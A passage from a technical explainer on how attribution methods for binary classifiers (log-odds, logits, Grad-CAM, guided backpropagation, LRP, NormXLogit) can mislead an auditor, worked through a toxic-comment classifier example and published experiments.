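| Rescaled: comment C | 0.378 | 0.622 |

With two classes, Noé and colleagues' method reduces to ordinary Shapley values in log-odds. They convert compositions to coordinates in which their two operations become ordinary addition and multiplication. Two classes need only one coordinate, (1/√2) × log(p1/p0), so a feature's coordinate is its log-odds Shapley value divided by √2. The coordinate is 2.12 for the insult and −1.06 for "thanks". Swapping the classes reverses the sign of each coordinate. Noé and colleagues say that ordinary Shapley values on the logit of one probability are enough for two classes.

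Compositions average the background data in log-odds, so their base value differs from that of SHAP's probability scores. If the three features occur independently in the website's comments, the base value for "toxic" is 0.148 instead of 0.214.

With three or more classes, compositions do add information, because no class's map is the negative of another's. In an example that sorts irises into three species, Noé and colleagues found that petal length, one of the two strongest features, mainly favoured *versicolor* over *setosa* and had almost no effect for or against *virginica*.

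## When each class has its own logit

Unlike the two probabilities, the logits of a two-output classifier have no fixed sum. One feature can raise or lower both logits, so their attribution maps need not be exact negatives of each other.

### Adding the same function to both logits

Adding the same function g of the input to both logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the logits, but it does change the attribution scores. With a method that is linear in the output, such as integrated gradients or Shapley values, each feature's score for either logit changes by its score for g.

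Suppose the toxic-comment classifier has two outputs, with half of the log-odds in one logit and minus half in the other:

z1 = −1 + 1.5 × insult + 1 × threat − 0.75 × thanks

z0 = 1 − 1.5 × insult − 1 × threat + 0.75 × thanks

The scores for these two logits are exact negatives. Now add 4 to both logits for an insult and −3 for a threat:

z1 = −1 + 5.5 × insult − 2 × threat − 0.75 × thanks

z0 = 1 + 2.5 × insult − 4 × threat + 0.75 × thanks

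The difference z1 − z0 is the same as before, so the website flags the same comments. But the threat in comment B now scores −2 for "toxic" and −4 for "harmless", as if it were evidence against both classes. An auditor who sees only the "toxic" map would report that the threat counted in the user's favour, although it still adds 2 to the log-odds of "toxic".

An auditor who deletes the threat and checks only the toxic logit will miss the mistake. That logit rises from 2.5 to 4.5, which seems to confirm the score of −2, but the probability of toxicity falls from 0.953 to 0.731.

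### The shared component

We can split each feature's two scores into a part that affects the prediction and a part that doesn't:

shared component = (score for z1 + score for z0) / 2

half-difference = (score for z1 − score for z0) / 2

| Feature | Toxic logit | Harmless logit | Shared component | Half-difference | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Threat | −2 | −4 | −3 | 1 | 2 |
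| "Thanks" | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | −1.5 |

The score for the toxic logit is the shared component plus the half-difference, and the score for the harmless logit is the shared component minus the half-difference. The log-odds score is twice the half-difference. The maps for the two logits are exact negatives only if every shared component is 0.

If the shared component is larger in absolute value than the half-difference, both scores have the sign of the shared component, and one of the two maps is misleading. The misleading map is the "harmless" one for the insult and the "toxic" one for the threat.

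The shared component can also distort comparisons between inputs. Suppose g increases by another 2 when a comment contains both an insult and a threat. The insult's Shapley value for the toxic logit is then 5.5 in comment A and 6.5 in comment B, but its log-odds score is still 3 in both.

Heat maps from convolutional networks have the same weakness. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) considers class activation maps, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. Adding the same amount to a feature map's weight for every class leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes that feature more prominent in the heat map.

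### Why logit gradients still look meaningful

In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that adding the same function of the input, g, to every logit adds the gradient of g to every logit's gradient but leaves the training loss and its gradient unchanged. They conclude that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own" and need not describe how the classifier decides. They list methods that rely on single logits, including one of their own.

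The argument proves that every softmax classifier has equivalents with misleading logit gradients, but it doesn't prove that ordinary training produces them. Srinivas and Fleuret wanted to know why, in practice, the logit gradients of image classifiers are often highly structured and seem to highlight relevant pixels.

Their hypothesis treats a classifier's logits as a model of the data:

p(x, class i) = exp(zi(x)) / Z

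where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all inputs and classes add up to 1. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives the softmax, so any softmax classifier contains such a model implicitly. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of a logit shows which changes would make the input more typical of that class. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients look meaningful because this implicit model resembles the real distribution of images in each class.

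This reading gives the shared component a meaning. Suppose 12% of toxic comments and 1.8% of harmless ones contain a threat, independently of their other features. Adding a threat makes a comment less typical of both classes, and lowers the log of its probability by about 2 within the toxic class and about 4 within the harmless class. These changes are the threat's scores in the table. They correctly describe how rare threats are, but the auditor wants to know how the classifier distinguishes the two classes.

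To test the hypothesis, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One version used score matching, which moves the implicit model closer to the real distribution, and another used a penalty that moves it further away. They then generated images by repeatedly adjusting random inputs to raise a class's logit, and measured how often a separate classifier assigned the images to the intended class.

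| Training | Accuracy on real images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Anti-score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

Next, they replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients with the image's mean pixel value and measured the classifier's accuracy. If the gradients identify unimportant pixels correctly, accuracy should stay high. It held up best for the networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty, and worst for the one trained with anti-score matching.

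Those two networks might simply cope better with missing pixels, so Srinivas and Fleuret also used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to remove from the ordinary network's inputs. Gradients from the same two networks again did best, beating even the ordinary network's own.

These results support the hypothesis that a better implicit model makes gradients more useful. But smoother gradients could be part of the explanation. The gradient penalty doesn't train the implicit model directly, yet it did at least as well as score matching at generating recognisable images. Srinivas and Fleuret also leave open why ordinary training would produce a good implicit model. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where possible, and to judge pixel-removal tests by changes in probability or accuracy instead of logits.

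Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju later revised this explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). They divide an image into a signal, which helps to distinguish the classes, and a distractor, which doesn't. In a picture of a cat or a dog, the animal is the signal and the background may be a distractor. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier highlight only the signal, so meaningful gradients don't require a model of the whole image.

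They also compared classifiers' gradients with those of a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, which they used to estimate the real distribution. On CIFAR-10, a similar set with 10 classes, the resemblance was weak for ordinary networks. It grew as training made the networks less sensitive to small changes in the input, but fell again when this training was strong enough to reduce accuracy. This makes the 2020 hypothesis less convincing for ordinary networks. The new theory doesn't justify interpreting the gradient of a single logit either, because it concerns the gradients of class probabilities, which g cannot change.

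### The case for probabilities

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour explaining probabilities. They give three main reasons:

- Adding g to all the logits changes the logit gradients but not the probability gradients. Two training runs could therefore produce networks with the same predictions and very different logit maps.
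- If a feature has the same gradient for every logit, it has no effect on the probabilities, but it can still be the brightest feature on a logit map.
- Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the log-probability of the correct class. The gradient of that class's probability is enough to calculate the gradient of the loss, whereas a calculation from logits needs the gradients of all of them.

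*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by adding the same term to every logit of VGG19, an image classifier. The term is 10 times the sum of the activations in the top-left corner of the last pooling layer. The network's predictions stay the same, but Grad-CAM maps computed from a logit now highlight the top-left corner of the image, whether the target is a football, a maze or a dog. The maps computed from probabilities don't change.

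The added term has no effect on the loss, so further training wouldn't remove it. Lerma and Lucas warn that anyone with access to a model repository could make such a change, and that it would be hard to notice.

A vendor could use this to hide bias from an auditor. Suppose a classifier unfairly raises the toxic logit by 1 and lowers the harmless logit by 1 for a dialect word. If the vendor subtracted 1 from both logits whenever the word appeared, the word would score 0 on the "toxic" map but still add 2 to the log-odds. However, the demonstration used a deliberate change and a few images, so it doesn't show how large the shared component is in ordinary networks.

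The main objection to using probabilities is saturation. Their gradients carry the factor p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. Lerma and Lucas concede that methods such as Grad-CAM may do better with logits for this reason. They expect this to be less of a problem for methods that add up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as integrated gradients. But adding up gradients along a path only avoids the vanishing gradient, and the total probability score still has an upper limit.

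Researchers still choose single logits to avoid saturation. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying inputs with missing parts, scores evidence with the logit of the predicted class because the gradient of the log-probability nearly vanishes for confident predictions. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) proposes adding a class's logit to its log-probability as a compromise. This sum doesn't saturate, but adding g to every logit still changes the sum by g.

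### Why log-odds avoid both problems

With two classes, the auditor doesn't have to choose between saturation and the shared component. The log-odds remove g by subtraction:

(z1 + g) − (z0 + g) = z1 − z0

The logit difference z1 − z0 also avoids the softmax's saturation, because its derivative is always 1 with respect to z1 and −1 with respect to z0. The table shows the gradient-times-input score for the threat in comment B, computed from the logits with g added.

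| Target output | Threat's score | Depends on g? | Shrinks as p1 approaches 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic logit | −2 | yes | no |
| Probability of toxic | 0.090 | no | yes |
| Log-probability of toxic | 0.095 | no | yes |
| Log-odds | 2 | no | no |

Lerma and Lucas suggest log-probabilities as a third option because log-probabilities are directly linked to the loss. In preliminary tests, the resulting maps mostly looked like those for probabilities. This may be partly because both scores shrink for confident predictions, as the table shows.

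They also say that integrated gradients has to explain probabilities to remain model-agnostic. Explaining log-odds also keeps it model-agnostic, because the probabilities determine the log-odds. Explaining a single logit does not, since two networks with identical probabilities can have different logits.

For more than two classes, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* uses log(p / (1 − p)), which compares one class with all the others combined. Other methods subtract one class's logit from another's. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) does this in its ContrastiveCAMs.

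Log-odds don't solve every problem with gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapid wave to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient greatly, and the same applies to log-odds. A wave of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 has a slope of up to 10 but changes the log-odds by at most 0.001. Methods that measure the total change from a baseline are much less sensitive to such a wave.

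### How large the shared component is in practice

The last layer of a two-output classifier usually computes each logit from the same list of activations, h:

z1 = w1 · h + b1

z0 = w0 · h + b0

The weight vectors w1 and w0 and the biases b1 and b0 are learned in training. The average of the two logits, which produces the shared component, is therefore

(z1 + z0) / 2 = (w1 + w0) · h / 2 + (b1 + b0) / 2

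If w1 + w0 is zero, the average is a constant, and every shared component is zero for methods that measure change from a baseline.

Let t1 be 1 if the correct label is "toxic" and 0 if it is "harmless", and let t0 = 1 − t1. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the class's probability minus its label, so

gradient for w1 = (p1 − t1) × h

gradient for w0 = (p0 − t0) × h = −(p1 − t1) × h

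The last step uses p0 = 1 − p1 and t0 = 1 − t1. The two gradients are exact opposites, so each training step subtracts from w0 whatever it adds to w1, and w0 + w1 keeps its random starting value. This is also true with Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each update by the size of past gradients, because those sizes are the same for both vectors.

The exception is weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero and so multiplies the sum of the final-layer weight vectors by 1 − (learning rate × weight decay) at each step. For any number of classes, the sum stays constant without weight decay and shrinks exponentially with it. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this as one of several conservation laws in training. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) likewise finds that weight decay is the only force that shrinks such quantities.

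Kunin and colleagues confirmed the prediction on VGG-16, an image classifier they trained for 100 passes through the Tiny ImageNet dataset. The measured sums followed the predicted curves almost perfectly and shrank faster with more weight decay.

The training settings determine how much of the sum remains. The first two rows below use a learning rate and weight decays from their experiments, and the third uses values typical of fine-tuning a language model.

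| Learning rate | Weight decay | Share of the sum left after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 90% |
| 0.00002 | 0.01 | 99.8% |

We therefore can't rely on weight decay to remove the shared component, especially in fine-tuned models. But a sum that keeps its starting value may still be small. Suppose the weights start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02, and deleting a word changes h by a vector of length 10. The word's shared component is then typically about 0.02 / √2 × 10 = 0.14. This would hardly affect the score of an insult with a half-difference of 1.5, but it could reverse the sign of the score for a weak word with a half-difference of 0.05.

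This estimate assumes that the change in h is unrelated to w1 + w0. The assumption is reasonable for a new final layer, because the gradient that reaches the earlier layers is (p1 − t1) × (w1 − w0) and doesn't depend on the sum.

The shared component may also be small because of neural collapse, a pattern that can appear late in training. In this pattern, each class's final weight vector lines up with that class's average activation, measured from the overall average. With two classes of equal size, these averages lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the overall average, so the weight vectors are opposites and sum to zero. Neural collapse is a limit that a particular classifier may not have reached.

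Kunin and colleagues measured weights rather than attribution scores, and their task had many classes, so their experiment doesn't show how large the shared component typically is in a binary classifier. An auditor with access to the weights can find its relative size by comparing the length of w1 + w0 with that of w1 − w0. The auditor can then remove the shared component without changing any prediction by subtracting the average of the two weight vectors from each vector and the average of the two biases from each bias. Each logit is then half the log-odds, with a minus sign for "harmless".

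### "Yes" and "no" as class logits

The website could instead ask a language model whether a comment is toxic and compare its logits for the tokens "yes" and "no". (A token is a word or part of a word.) The argument about opposite gradients doesn't apply to this classifier, because the model learned to choose among all the tokens in its vocabulary.

Suppose the correct next token in a training example is "yes", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "no" 0.3 and all other tokens 0.2 in total. The gradient for "yes" is −0.5 × h and the gradient for "no" is 0.3 × h. A training step therefore adds more of h to the weight vector of "yes" than it subtracts from that of "no", so their sum moves towards h. When the correct token is "the", the step pushes both vectors away from h. Only the sum of the weight vectors over the whole vocabulary stays constant.

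Training can give the "yes" and "no" logits a large shared component, since both words are likely after a yes-or-no question and unlikely almost everywhere else. Words that show an answer is due may raise both logits strongly without favouring either answer.

Explaining the probability of "yes" doesn't solve this. Suppose adding "Answer yes or no" to the prompt has this effect:

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
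|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Probability of "no" | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Log-odds of "yes" against "no" | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The instruction raises both probabilities by taking probability from other tokens, so it gets a positive score on both maps. But "yes" is three times as likely as "no" with or without the instruction, so the log-odds correctly give it a score of 0. The difference between the two logits equals these log-odds, since the rest of the vocabulary scales both probabilities by the same factor.

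Fine-tuning the model on yes-or-no answers doesn't necessarily remove the shared component. Once the two probabilities add up to almost 1, the loss gradients with respect to the two logits are nearly opposite, so further training largely preserves the sum of the logits.

### NormXLogit

Some recent methods still score each label by its own logit. Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, present a fast method for language models that needs only one run of the model and no gradients. A text classifier normally applies its last layer, the classification head, to one special token that represents the whole text. NormXLogit applies the head to every token's final activations instead, and takes the logit of the predicted label. It then multiplies this logit by the length of the token's input embedding, because rarer and more informative words tend to have longer embeddings:

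score = length of embedding × the token's logit for the label

The method scores the other label by using that label's logit in the same formula. Abbasi and colleagues take the sign to show whether a token supports or opposes a label, but they don't subtract one label's logit from the other's.

NormXLogit is even more exposed to shared shifts than methods with a baseline, because adding a constant to both biases also changes its scores. Suppose "great" in a film review has an embedding of length 1.5 and logits of 3 for "positive" and −2 for "negative". Adding 4 to both biases gives:

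| | Score for "positive" | Score for "negative" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 4.5 | −3 | 7.5 |
| With 4 added to both biases | 10.5 | 3 | 7.5 |

The classifier's predictions are identical, but "great" now seems to support both labels. The change can also reorder the words, because it adds more to the scores of words with longer embeddings. Subtracting one label's scores from the other's removes the problem. If a two-label head starts with small random weights and zero biases, the two maps should often be close to negatives of each other anyway, by the training argument, but this has to be checked for each model.

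Abbasi and colleagues tested the method on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with positive or negative labels. They removed the highest-scoring tokens, or kept only those, and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. The table gives averages over different proportions of tokens.

| Test and method | LLAMA 2 | DeBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tokens removed (higher is better), NormXLogit | 0.341 | 0.386 | 0.423 |
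| Top tokens removed, integrated gradients | 0.220 | 0.346 | 0.367 |
| Only top tokens kept (lower is better), NormXLogit | 0.177 | 0.200 | 0.171 |
| Only top tokens kept, integrated gradients | 0.256 | 0.188 | 0.165 |

NormXLogit did better than integrated gradients on all three models at finding tokens whose removal matters. But these tests use only the ranking of tokens for the predicted label. They don't evaluate the scores for the other label, or whether a positive score means a token favours one label over the other.

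Another of their experiments is closer to the "yes" and "no" case, because it treats every token in the vocabulary as a possible label. RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, had to choose between forms such as "itself" and "themselves" in "This government alarms ___". The word "government" determines the answer, so a good method should rank it highly. Scores for the correct form did this better than scores for the wrong form.

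Scores for the word "plural", which was not one of the options, did better still. Abbasi and colleagues attribute this to the task, which depends on whether words are singular or plural. A token's logit can therefore reflect how closely a word is associated with that token, without showing why the model chose one answer over another. An auditor who explains only the "yes" logit could mistake this association for the reason behind the model's answer, and should instead explain the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits.

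## Methods that give both classes similar maps

The same word can appear in red on both class maps of a two-output classifier because it raises both logits. An attribution method that discards signs can also cause this, even in a classifier with a single logit, where the two maps should be exact negatives. Some software discards the signs only when it draws the map, while other methods discard them at every layer of the network.

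### Absolute values

In comment C, the insult scores 3 and "thanks" scores −1.5 for the log-odds of "toxic". For "harmless", they score −3 and 1.5. If the software takes absolute values, both maps show 3 and 1.5. For a single-output classifier, the two maps are then identical for every input, so they show how much each word mattered but not which class it favoured.

Absolute values are standard for gradient maps of images, where software usually sums the absolute gradients of a pixel's colour channels. They are also common in evaluations. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares a network's maps before and after randomising its weights, and ranks pixels by absolute score because the sign conventions of the two maps may differ. This ranking works for comparing which pixels matter, but it can't detect when all of a map's signs have flipped.

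### The ReLU in Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM ends with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. *Grad-CAM* argues that negative pixels probably belong to other classes, and reports that maps without the ReLU locate objects less well. A binary classifier has only one other class, so the ReLU removes the evidence for that class from the map.

The toxic-comment classifier has no feature maps, but applying a ReLU to its scores has the same effect. The table uses comment C with a single logit, and comment B with the two logits that share a large component.

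| Comment and classifier | Feature | "Toxic" map | "Harmless" map |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, one logit | Insult | 3 | 0 |
| | "Thanks" | 0 | 1.5 |
| B, two logits | Insult | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| | Threat | 0 | 0 |

With one logit, the two classes' maps can't overlap, because a number and its negative can't both be positive. *Grad-CAM* also proposes a "counterfactual" map, which negates the gradients to highlight regions that count against a class. For a single-output classifier, this is the other class's map.

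When the classifier has two logits, both maps show the insult and neither shows the threat, although the threat adds 2 to the log-odds. If the software then divides each map by its largest score, the two maps for comment B become identical.

*Beyond Softmax* uses the term "sign collapse" for cases like the threat's, where a shift common to all classes makes a highlighted region vanish. The paper's remedy is to train a second final layer with a separate sigmoid for each class and compute the maps from that layer. In a binary task, the two sigmoids would learn the same distinction with opposite labels, so their logits should be close to negatives of each other.

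Some software also discards negative values earlier, by ignoring negative gradients when it calculates the weight of each feature map. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) found implementations that do this but still use the name Grad-CAM. Suppose a feature map has two cells, and the gradients of the log-odds for them are 2 and −1. Ordinary Grad-CAM gives the map a weight of 0.5 for "toxic" and −0.5 for "harmless". With positive gradients only, the weights are 1 and 0.5, so the same region can appear on both maps even with a single logit.

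### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at every hidden layer. To see the effect, suppose the toxic-comment classifier has two hidden units:

h1 = 4 × insult + 2 × threat + 1 × thanks

h2 = 1 × insult + 2.5 × thanks

log-odds = −2 + h1 − h2

This is the same classifier as before, because h1 − h2 equals 3 × insult + 2 × threat − 1.5 × thanks. For "toxic", the gradient is 1 at h1 and −1 at h2. Guided backpropagation replaces the −1 with 0, so only h1's inputs get a score. For "harmless", the signs are reversed and only h2's inputs get a score. For a comment with all three features, the results are:

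| Feature | Gradient, "toxic" | Guided backpropagation, "toxic" | Guided backpropagation, "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Threat | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "Thanks" | −1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

"Thanks" now appears to support both classes. Subtracting the "harmless" scores from the "toxic" ones recovers the correct gradient, but only because this network has a single hidden layer. In a deeper network, the method discards signals several times, and subtraction can't restore them.

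On image classifiers, the maps for different classes can be almost indistinguishable. *Grad-CAM* tested this with 43 online workers, using photographs that contained objects from two categories. The workers saw a map for one of the categories and had to say which. They were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation, no better than guessing, and 61% of the time when the researchers multiplied its maps by Grad-CAM's.

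Nie, Zhang and Patel argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. This would explain why its maps look clean but hardly depend on the class.

### LRP with positive contributions only

One version of LRP divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. Researchers call it the z⁺ rule, or LRP with α = 1 and β = 0.

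In comment C, h1 is 5 and h2 is 3.5. Only h1 contributes positively to the log-odds of "toxic", so it receives the whole score and passes 4/5 to the insult and 1/5 to "thanks". For "harmless", h2 receives the whole score and passes 1/3.5 to the insult and 2.5/3.5 to "thanks". The two classes therefore use different hidden units and get different maps, but these aren't negatives of each other, and within each map both words have the same sign.

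In deeper networks, the difference between the maps fades. Suppose the network has several layers that each divide the scores of two units in these same proportions. The insult's share of the total would be:

| Layers | "Toxic" map | "Harmless" map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 29% |
| 2 | 70% | 43% |
| 5 | 60% | 57% |
| 10 | 58.9% | 58.7% |

After ten layers, the choice of class has almost no effect on how the score is divided.

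### Why depth removes class information

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that this happens under fairly general conditions. Under the z⁺ rule, going back through a layer means multiplying the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. The product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which can be written as

C = c γᵀ

where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying C by any vector v gives c × (γ · v), which is always a multiple of c. The class determines v, so it can change only the brightness or overall sign of the map, and software usually removes differences in brightness by normalising.

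Sixt and colleagues tested several methods on 200 images by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. They used a measure of image similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Methods affected by the problem scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical.

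They also replaced the scores at a late layer with two random vectors and propagated both back to the input. If the vectors end up parallel, the information from later layers is lost. The cosine similarity between the two vectors reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified methods, including guided backpropagation. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which is equivalent to gradient times input in common ReLU networks.

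DeepLIFT avoids the problem because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues separated the two, DeepLIFT's maps lost class information too. This is good evidence that discarding or isolating negative contributions causes the failure. However, the proof doesn't cover every method they tested, such as guided backpropagation, which isn't a simple product of matrices.

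An auditor therefore can't tell from the name "LRP" alone whether maps depend on the class. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) lists LRP among the class-sensitive methods, possibly because the paper used a different rule. Even LRP with α = 2 and β = 1, which includes some negative contributions, lost class information in Sixt and colleagues' tests. An auditor should report the rule and its settings.

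They suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because the usual test images contain only one object, so nobody expected separate evidence for a second class. They also think it may matter less in some binary tasks, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where the images contain little conflicting evidence. But comments, such as comment C, often contain conflicting evidence.

### Tests with generated features

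Natural images make it hard to test whether a map follows the class, because nobody knows which features the network uses for each class. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, avoided this problem by generating the features from the network itself. They started with an image of random noise and optimised a small patch until it activated one class, while penalising any effect on a second class.

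In one experiment, the image contained a single patch, which raised the output for class *a* and left the output for class *b* unchanged. A good method should highlight the patch in the map for *a* but not in the map for *b*. In the other experiment, the image contained one patch for each class, and the highlighted area should switch from one patch to the other when the map is for the other class.

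With two patches, Khakzar and colleagues measured how much the maps overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical maps. With one patch, they measured how strongly each map concentrated on it, then correlated the two classes' values across images. Lower is better in both columns. The table shows seven of the nine methods.

| Method | Two patches: overlap | One patch: correlation |
|---|---|---|
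| Extremal Perturbation | 0.039 | 0.759 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.176 | 0.050 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.344 | 0.759 |
| Gradient | 0.469 | 0.684 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.469 | 0.845 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.507 | 0.934 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.555 | 0.979 |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves a prediction, and DeepSHAP is SHAP's version of DeepLIFT. Grad-CAM was the only method that did well in both experiments. Extremal Perturbation separated two patches almost perfectly, but when there was only one patch, it tended to select that patch for both classes.

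The single-patch results may understate how well methods that score individual pixels work. The patch as a whole has no effect on the output for class *b*, but some of its pixels may raise that output while others lower it. A correct pixel map could then highlight the patch for both classes.

This experiment also doesn't transfer directly to binary classifiers. If the target output is the log-odds or, in a two-class model, the probability, a feature can't affect "toxic" without affecting "harmless" equally in the opposite direction. The correlation would also be misleading because it uses the ratio of the average score inside the patch to the average outside. Reversing all the signs leaves that ratio unchanged, so even a perfect method would get a correlation of 1, the worst possible result.

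### Overlap between the top two classes

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) made two maps for each natural image, one for the most probable class and one for the second most probable, and calculated what share of the top 5% of pixels the two maps had in common. They sampled 1,000 images per network and dataset and kept those that the network classified correctly.

A method counted as class-sensitive if a statistical test showed that its median overlap was below 50%. This is a lenient threshold, since two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by only about 5%. The table shows which methods passed on networks trained on ImageNet.

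| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | no | yes | no | no |
| Ablation-CAM | no | yes | no | no |
| LayerCAM | yes | yes | no | no |
| Grad-CAM++ | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Score-CAM | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CASE | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The result also depended on which layer they explained. When they moved from DenseNet's last convolutional layer to the normalisation layer after it, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed.

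CASE is a variant of Grad-CAM. It takes the gradient for the chosen class and removes the part along the average gradient of the three classes most often confused with it. Its maps differ more between classes than Grad-CAM's, but they are not clearly better at finding influential pixels. On ResNet, hiding the top 5% of pixels lowered the network's confidence by 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, a difference that could be due to chance.

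CASE would produce a blank map for a binary classifier whose class gradients are exact opposites. If the chosen class has gradient v, the only competing class has gradient −v. CASE removes the part of v that lies along the competing class's gradient, which in this case is all of v. Williamson and colleagues checked for this problem and found no near-zero gradients in 4,774 maps, but their networks had at least 100 classes.

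### When similar maps are correct

Williamson and colleagues treat high overlap between the two classes' maps as a failure of the method. But Khakzar and colleagues expect different maps only if different features contribute to the two outputs, and point out that natural images don't guarantee this. The two most probable classes for a photograph are often similar animals, and a network may well use the same head or fur for both.

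With two classes, the same features should matter to both. *Grad-CAM* describes a network trained to distinguish doctors from nurses, which relied on faces and hairstyles because most doctors in the training images were men and most nurses were women. If long hair raises the log-odds of "nurse", it lowers the log-odds of "doctor" by the same amount. Unsigned maps for both classes should therefore highlight the hair, and a method that highlighted it for only one class would omit its effect on the other.

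The result of an overlap test can depend entirely on how the software treats signs. For a single-output classifier, the same integrated gradients scores would give 100% overlap between the two classes' top pixels if the software takes absolute values, and 0% if it applies a ReLU, provided enough pixels on each map still have nonzero scores after the ReLU.

Different maps don't prove that a method is accurate either. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged four images in a grid and gave each one its own classification head, so that no image could affect another's output. Two of the images belonged to the same class. Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole grid, so it highlighted both, although only one could have influenced the output. Integrated gradients and gradient times input located the right image almost perfectly.

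Khakzar and colleagues found the opposite order, with Grad-CAM doing better. Part of Grad-CAM's usual advantage may come from explaining only the last layers of the network. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the same late layer in an ordinary grid, it located images about as well as Grad-CAM.

### A fair test for two classes

A fair test asks whether each score has the right sign, because in a binary task the sign is what distinguishes the classes. An auditor can run it in four steps:

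1. Delete or replace one feature at a time in a set of comments, and record whether the log-odds of "toxic" rise or fall.
2. Select equal numbers of features whose removal lowers the log-odds and features whose removal raises them.
3. Compute signed scores for the log-odds of each class, with no absolute values, final ReLU or rescaling.
4. Check that features whose removal lowers the log-odds have positive scores for "toxic" and negative scores for "harmless", and that the others have the reverse.

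In comment C, deleting the insult lowers the log-odds by 3 and deleting "thanks" raises them by 1.5. Integrated gradients gives both words the correct sign on both maps. Guided backpropagation gives both words positive scores on both maps, so half of its signs are wrong. The z⁺ rule gives the two words the same sign within each map, so one of the two signs in each map must be wrong.

Equal numbers of features that raise and lower the log-odds of "toxic" matter because a method that gives every feature a positive score for "toxic" would otherwise look accurate on toxic comments. If 180 of 200 features raise the log-odds, this method gets 90% of the signs right on the "toxic" map. With 100 of each kind, it gets 50%, the same as guessing.

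As before, the auditor should measure the log-odds instead of a single logit, and delete repeated features together.

Deletion and Shapley values can disagree when features interact, so a method can get a few signs wrong without being faulty. But if it gets most of the signs wrong for features that count against "toxic", it can't show an auditor which class a word supports.

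## Contrasting the two classes for one input

In the two-output classifier with a shared component, the insult in comment B scores 5.5 for "toxic" and 2.5 for "harmless". The auditor can't tell from either score alone why the classifier favored "toxic". Contrastive attribution addresses this with one map, computed for the difference between the two class logits. With two classes, this difference is the log-odds, and anything that moves both logits equally cancels out.

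### Making the map

The procedure has four steps, and their order matters:

1. Set the target output to z1 − z0 and choose a baseline.
2. Compute one signed score for each feature.
3. Add up the scores and check that the sum equals the input's log-odds minus the baseline's log-odds.
4. Only then take absolute values, clip or normalise.

With the empty comment as the baseline, comment B's scores are 3 for the insult and 2 for the threat. They add up to 5, which matches the rise in log-odds from −2 to 3. If the auditor had explained the toxic logit by mistake, the scores would be 5.5 and −2, which add up to 3.5 instead of 5.

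The check works only for complete methods, whose scores add up to the change in the target output between the baseline and the input. Gradient times input and Grad-CAM can fail it even with the right target output. With integrated gradients, a small gap between the sum and the change usually means that the software used too few points along the path. Passing the check doesn't show that the method divided the total correctly among the features.

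The auditor can also compute a map for each logit and subtract one from the other. For a method that is linear in the output, this gives the same scores as attributing the logit difference directly, provided all runs use the same baseline and random samples. Guided backpropagation isn't linear, so the two approaches can give different maps.

### Normalising too early

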